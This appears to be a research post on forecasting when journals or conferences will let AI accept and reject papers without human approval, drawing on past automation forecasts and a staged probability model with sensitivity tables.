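Ngo was roughly right about AI's ability, but AI did not replace human reviewers. ICLR (2026) still held people responsible for their reviews and flagged the ones that AI had probably written, so anyone who had used the forecast to predict ICLR's rules would have been wrong.

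### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals now want more radiologists than they can find. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

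Hinton was too early about what AI could do as well as about when it would replace radiologists, since AI alone still hasn't reliably beaten them. Following his advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm. Training takes at least five years after medical school in the United States, so if the country had stopped accepting trainees in 2016, it would have had almost no new radiologists from about 2021.

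Radiologists also do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. Even a perfect AI reader would have left them with nearly two-thirds of their work, including talking to patients and advising other doctors.

The lesson of Hinton's mistake may not apply to refereeing, partly because a referee's report is a single task that researchers do in their spare time, usually unpaid. A journal can stop asking for reports without abolishing anyone's job.

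### Jobs that consist of judging

The best-known forecast of machines replacing workers is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then used features such as the need for originality or persuasion to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne thought the jobs at high risk might be automatable within "a decade or two", meaning by some point between 2023 and 2033.

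| Occupation | Probability | US employment since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 99% | Up by roughly a tenth |
| Credit analysts | 98% | Slightly up |
| Umpires, referees and other sports officials | 98% | Little changed |
| Judges and magistrates | 40% | Little changed |
| Arbitrators and mediators | 6% | Little changed |

The employment column roughly summarizes counts by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Anyone who read 99% as the chance that underwriters would soon be out of work was badly wrong.

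Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do the work of each occupation, not whether employment would fall, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. Judged by what computers can do, their predictions fared better than employment figures suggest. Software now approves many loans and has replaced the line judges at three of the four biggest tennis tournaments. Their ranking of occupations was less successful. They gave arbitrators a much lower probability of automation than judges, yet an AI already drafts some arbitration decisions for a person to sign.

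Employment is also a poor measure of how much a machine decides, because the amount of work can grow. Three leading AI conferences received 45,354 papers in 2025. If AI had taken over reviewing 60% of them, people would still have had 18,142 to review, more than the conferences' total in 2020, so someone counting human referees would have missed the change.

### Driverless cars

Cars produced the clearest series of failed deadlines:

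| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | True with an employee at the wheel; without one in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced taxis without a steering wheel | 2021 | Never produced |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Almost none were |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None; a small service began in 2025 with an employee in each car |

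A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk promised fully autonomous cars within about a year. Counting each promise as a separate failed forecast would exaggerate the evidence, because Musk was repeating one mistake and had a financial interest in selling cars.

Earlier predictions about self-driving cars had been too pessimistic. *The New Division of Labor* (2004), by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars were driving themselves on public roads. Driving fits the common summary of past predictions, since experts expected cars to gain the ability later than they did, and companies then expected them to replace human drivers too soon.

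### Does the pattern hold?

The pattern only partly holds for forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The tournament forecasters predicted abilities would arrive much later than they did, and Cotra's 2026 forecasts were somewhat too late, but the 2025 survey was about right and AI 2027 was too early. One forecaster's *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* reports errors in both directions. AI could write a mostly coherent book two years before the deadline, but still couldn't reliably earn an achievement in a randomly chosen video game.

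Famous predictions have fared very differently from systematic ones. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 public claims about 2025, nine of which overestimated AI. One person gave a 60% chance that an AI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and another expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The post acknowledges that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of AI.

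This selection can make forecasts look biased when they aren't. Suppose 200 people forecast an event that will happen in 2035. Their forecasts are right on average, with a standard deviation of six years, and journalists quote the ten earliest. Those ten will be about 12 years too early on average, and anyone who sees only them will conclude that experts are far too optimistic.

Nearly all the evidence that people expect replacement too early comes from quoted forecasts such as Hinton's, Musk's and Zimmer's, which are memorable because they were wrong. Plenty of people in 2016 must have expected radiologists to still have jobs in 2026, but nobody collects those forecasts. There seems to be no large set of replacement forecasts made on questions fixed in advance, so the size of the typical error is unknown.

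The closest systematic evidence comes from only two questions, both about green technology. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic on both. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These technologies may have arrived late because, like unsupervised AI, they need investment and permission as well as a working machine.

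Revenue is the strongest counterexample. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that respondents underestimated revenue even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone.

But companies can spend heavily on AI while a person still checks everything it produces. The revenue figures suggest that people expected supervised use to come later than it did, but they are weak evidence about unsupervised use. In peer review, similarly, some ICLR referees apparently used AI against the rules, while area chairs still controlled the decisions.

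Some failed predictions were only slightly early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* lists this among the predictions that turned out wrong, and it was wrong about code in general. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for them the prediction was probably about a year early.

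Grading forecasts before their deadlines also overstates the share that were too cautious. A forecast that was too cautious can be marked wrong as soon as AI does the task, but one that was too optimistic can't be marked wrong until its deadline passes. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Predictions rated "on track" in 2026 can still fail in 2027, so the scorecard is not yet strong evidence of the essay's accuracy.

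### How far to correct a forecast

The size of the error depends mostly on who made the forecast. Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait gives a rough comparison, where 1 is perfect and a lower number means that AI arrived sooner than expected:

| Forecast | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters on Olympiad gold | 0.2 |
| Experts on Olympiad gold | 0.4 |
| Cotra on her tasks for 2026 | 0.7–0.8 |
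| AI Futures Project on 2025 | 1.5 |

No single correction fits all of these. When a general panel forecasts when AI will match humans, shortening the wait by about a quarter seems reasonable. If a panel expected that in 2036, ten years from now, AI would match referees at choosing papers, the corrected date would be mid-2034. The Olympiad result alone would justify a much larger cut, but it is one event in a field where AI developers can check answers automatically. Cotra warns that her tasks were also easier for AI than most work because she chose ones that were easy to specify. Forecasts from people who already expect very fast progress don't need this correction.

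Forecasters who record each assumption behind a prediction can correct the one that failed instead of moving every date by the same amount. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of two older models of AI timelines, by Cotra and by Davidson. Both models were close on company spending and the price of computing power, but they badly underestimated how quickly better algorithms would make that computing power more useful. Algorithmic progress ran at about 200% a year, several times what the models had assumed.

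The record on adoption is a good reason to distrust confident short deadlines from people who build or sell the technology. Hinton predicted five years, and more than ten have now passed without his prediction coming true. Brin also predicted five, but it took eight before the public could ride without an employee at the wheel, and then only in part of one metropolitan area. When such a person predicts that AI will take over a whole job, it is sensible to at least double the predicted wait. The case for doubling is much weaker when the prediction covers only the easy part of a job, such as rejecting the weakest submissions, because institutions have often allowed that kind of automation within a few years.

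A predicted adoption date based on past waiting times needs no extra time added, because those waits already include the years of institutional delay caused by liability, rules and tradition. Doubling them would count the same obstacles twice.

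## Combining the evidence into a date

The findings so far are enough to work through one forecast of the full handover, in which an AI both accepts and rejects papers and nobody has to approve its decisions.

### The question

> When will a journal or conference that existed in 2016 and received at least 1,000 submissions in 2025 first let an AI accept and reject ordinary research papers, under published rules that don't require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect?

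The AI has to decide on at least 100 papers within a year and accept at least 20 of them. "Ordinary" papers are those in the main track, written by people with whatever AI help the venue permits.

The closest anyone has come to peer review without human oversight is Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI models scored 253 complete papers, and that only the 79 with an average of at least 4 out of 6 went on to human experts. The other 174 were apparently rejected on AI scores alone. The conference doesn't count as peer review without human oversight, because it was new, its papers weren't ordinary and people made the final choice.

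Some other kinds of AI reviewing wouldn't count either. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes an AI that scored 57,455 biology preprints, but no journal accepted or rejected a paper as a result. The repository of AI-vetted papers that Jayaram and colleagues suggest wouldn't count because it would be a new venue.

### Three waits

The wait has three steps: from now to parity, from parity to readiness, and from readiness to adoption. The tables below give the chance that each step happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. A 20% chance each year means a median wait of about three years. Each step takes at least a year because conferences run once a year and set their rules in advance.

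Parity here means choosing papers for a selective venue as well as a second human committee would.

| Year | Chance of parity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | GPT-5 Pro ranked papers about as well as one more expert would, but only 45 papers, all in social science |
| 2028 | 35% | AI forecasters caught up with professionals in about a year |
| 2029 onwards | 25% | Judgement: two years of failure would suggest a more serious obstacle |

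No finding gives these percentages directly, so the first two are also partly judgement. They imply a 54.5% chance of parity by the end of 2028 (1 − 0.70 × 0.65). The estimate is not lower partly because AI reviews may be getting more accurate. King and Worthington found that AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, whereas older models had made more errors of this kind than the best human reviewers. But they cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

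| Year | Chance of readiness, once at parity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | 20% | Judgement: somebody has to organise a large trial, and AI reviewers still share errors and are easy to game |
| 2030 onwards | 30% | A compromise between medical trials and chess |

The medical trials suggest almost no gap, but people stayed useful in chess for 12 to 25 years, which corresponds to a chance of only 3–6% a year. The 30% estimate gives more weight to the medical trials because few editors will study an AI's weaknesses as closely as correspondence chess players did.

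After human review, the Agents4Science organisers accepted 48 of the 79 papers that had passed the AI stage. The 31 rejections don't prove that the human check improved the programme, since any conference has to be selective. But one AI reviewer called a paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected its authors of showing only their positive results.

| Year | Chance of adoption, once ready | Basis |
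|---|---|---|
| 2029–2030 | 5% | Current rules, which all point the other way |
| 2031 onwards | 20% | Past cases outside medicine give 6.5%, tripled by judgement |

The four non-medical cases include 31 years of supervised use (10 for essays, 11 for tennis, 9 for taxis and 1 for arbitration). Two institutions handed over the whole task in that time, which gives the rate of 6.5% a year. Tripling it is a big adjustment, but there are two reasons to raise it. The 31 years include time when the machines weren't yet good enough, which the two earlier tables already account for. Also, any of hundreds of journals and conferences could be the first to hand over reviewing, and many of them are short of referees.

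The low figure for 2029–2030 reflects venues' current positions. AAAI cites its code of ethics when it leaves decisions to people, and a programme chair probably can't change that code alone. ICML's chairs agreed that their top priority was to keep paper evaluation from being delegated to AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires a referee who uses AI on a review to also submit an assessment written without it. There may be political resistance too. Musgrave describes the suspicion that a journal's official prompt would lock in whatever views dominate the field when it is written.

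### Adding up the years

At the end of 2026, all of the probability is on "no parity". Each year, some of it moves one step along. In 2030, for example:

- parity: 25% of 34.1 = 8.5 points move from "no parity" to "parity"
- readiness: 30% of 50.2 = 15.1 points move from "parity" to "ready"
- adoption: 5% of 15.4 = 0.8 points move from "ready" to "adopted"

| End of | No parity | Parity, not ready | Ready, not adopted | Adopted |
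|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 45.5% | 48.5% | 6.0% | 0 |
| 2029 | 34.1% | 50.2% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 2030 | 25.6% | 43.7% | 29.7% | 1.1% |
| 2031 | 19.2% | 37.0% | 36.8% | 7.0% |
| 2032 | 14.4% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 14.4% |
| 2036 | 4.6% | 12.9% | 35.9% | 46.7% |
| 2037 | 3.4% | 10.1% | 32.5% | 53.9% |
| 2045 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 88.2% |
| 2046 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% | 90.3% |

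The median date is 2037, when the last column passes 50%. The 80% range runs from 2032, when it passes 10%, to 2046, when it passes 90%. In 2032, the most likely situation is that an AI is ready but no venue has adopted it.

This method assumes that every step happens eventually, so it can't account for the possibility that journals will always want a person to approve a paper.

### Which assumption matters most

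Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | 10% | Median | 90% | Shift in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2037 | 2046 | |
| Medical cases instead of the others | 2037 | 2057 | 2110 | 20 years later |
| Slower trend | 2034 | 2043 | 2059 | 6 years later |
| Stricter error standard | 2033 | 2040 | 2052 | 3 years later |
| A venue drops the check early | 2030 | 2035 | 2044 | 2 years earlier |

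The choice of past cases affects the forecast far more than anything else. The medical cases contain 93 years of supervised use and one full handover, for diabetic eye disease. That is a rate of 1.1% a year before 2031 and about 3% a year after the same tripling. Peer review is more like essay scoring than reading ECGs, but the medical cases still deserve some weight. The better forecast gives the medical run 20% weight and the main run 80%. This moves the median by only a year, to 2038, but widens the range by moving the 90% point from 2046 to 2059.

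The slower trend assumes that AI improves at about half its recent speed, in line with METR's older doubling time of seven months. It halves the yearly chances of both parity and readiness. A slowdown is plausible, and Naam already sees slower progress in ordinary work than in tests. The measured speed also depends on the tasks tested. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

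The earlier draft question counted an unsupervised AI as ready if it made at most two more wrong decisions per 100 papers than a supervised one. The stricter standard allows at most 0.5 more. A trial's margin of error shrinks with the square root of its size, so detecting a gap a quarter as large takes 16 times as many papers, or 16,000 instead of 1,000. Few venues receive that many, so this run halves the chance of readiness each year. The stricter standard would be hard to justify for peer review, given how noisy it already is. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated a conference with reviewers as noisy as those at NeurIPS, and the conference missed 37% of the papers that belonged in the top quarter. It accepted a weaker paper in place of each one, so about 18 of every 100 decisions were wrong.

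In the last run, venues have a 10% chance each year, starting in 2029, of handing decisions to an AI that has reached parity but isn't ready. This annual figure is pure judgement. Adding this possibility moves the median by only two years, but it raises the chance of adoption by the end of 2030 from 1% to 10%.

The reviewing workload creates pressure to drop the human check. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, three-quarters of which went to papers that the conference rejected. The human check can also weaken without any change in the rules. In Dudík's survey, 36.5% of the ICML reviewers who were allowed limited use of AI admitted to at least one use that the policy prohibited.

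But an overloaded conference could reduce its reviewing work in other ways. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors rank short summaries of each other's papers, and that only the top 30% or so get full reviews. In their simulation, this cuts the work from 6 hours per submission to 3.8. Adding an AI that rejects the least-prepared fifth of papers cuts it only to 3.4. If they are right, a conference could get most of the relief without letting AI decide anything. Their figures assume that a ranking of summaries is no noisier than a full review, but nobody has measured this.

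### Common mistakes

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who reads King and Worthington's paper, the Times Higher Education article about it and a few blog posts about it has still seen only one study. If that study justifies doubling the odds of parity in 2027, a 30% chance rises to 46%, but counting the study three times raises it to 77%. A forecaster whose estimate moves whenever somebody writes about an old result may be making this mistake.

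Double counting can also make a forecast look better confirmed than it is. The main run's median of 2037 is close to the 2035 date taken directly from the non-medical cases, but the adoption table uses those same cases, so the agreement isn't independent support.

The calculation above makes a different mistake by treating the three waits as independent. Faster progress in AI would bring both parity and readiness forward, and it would also increase the pressure to adopt by helping people write more papers. If each pair of waits had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total would rise from about 6.3 years to 8.8, and the main run's 80% range would be about 20 years wide instead of 14. Some correlations could also be negative, if very fast progress frightened institutions into keeping people in charge. Forecasters also treat the waits as independent when they move the parity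 date by three years without reconsidering the other two waits.

A date without a range hides the uncertainty in the forecast. In the main run, 2037 has only a 7% chance, and even the most likely year, 2034, has 8%. A forecaster who can't say what they would think if AI still couldn't do this work without oversight in 2040 probably picked a date without working out a distribution.

Finally, forecasters often answer an easier question than the one asked. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Evidence about the first job is of little use in predicting when AI will do the second. Forecasters on Metaculus give a 70% chance that AI will be resolving the site's questions by 2030. That would also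 hand judgement to AI, but Metaculus asks for questions with clear written criteria, and no such criteria exist for a paper's importance. The simplest way to spot an easier question is to check whether any of the evidence behind a date involves a decision to accept a paper.

### When to change the forecast

One full review a year is enough, preferably in the autumn, when several large conferences have published their rules for the following year. Each effect below comes from rerunning the calculation with one change.

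| Observation | What to change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, AI chooses papers as well as a second committee in a fair test | Parity reached | 2 years earlier |
| By the end of 2028, AI has failed every such test | Parity not reached | 2 years later |
| By the end of 2028, a large trial finds that editors no longer improve an AI's decisions | Readiness reached | 4 years earlier |
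| A large trial finds that editors correct many more decisions than they spoil | Halve the yearly chance of readiness | About 3 years later |
| By the end of 2030, an established venue lets AI reject papers without approval | Raise adoption from 20% to 30% a year | 1–2 years earlier |
| By the end of 2030, no established venue has done so | Lower adoption from 20% to 10% a year | 4 years later |

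The second row applies only if somebody runs the tests. If nobody does, AI may have reached parity without anyone noticing, so the forecast should hardly change.

Most news about AI and peer review should not change the forecast. Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) reports that a very large publisher is helping to develop an AI assistant for peer review. The CHI conference on human-computer interaction is piloting several AI tools for 2027, but *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people remain responsible. Both are supervised uses, which the forecast already assumes will spread. The adoption estimates should change if Springer Nature lets one of its journals send out the tool's rejections before an editor has approved them.
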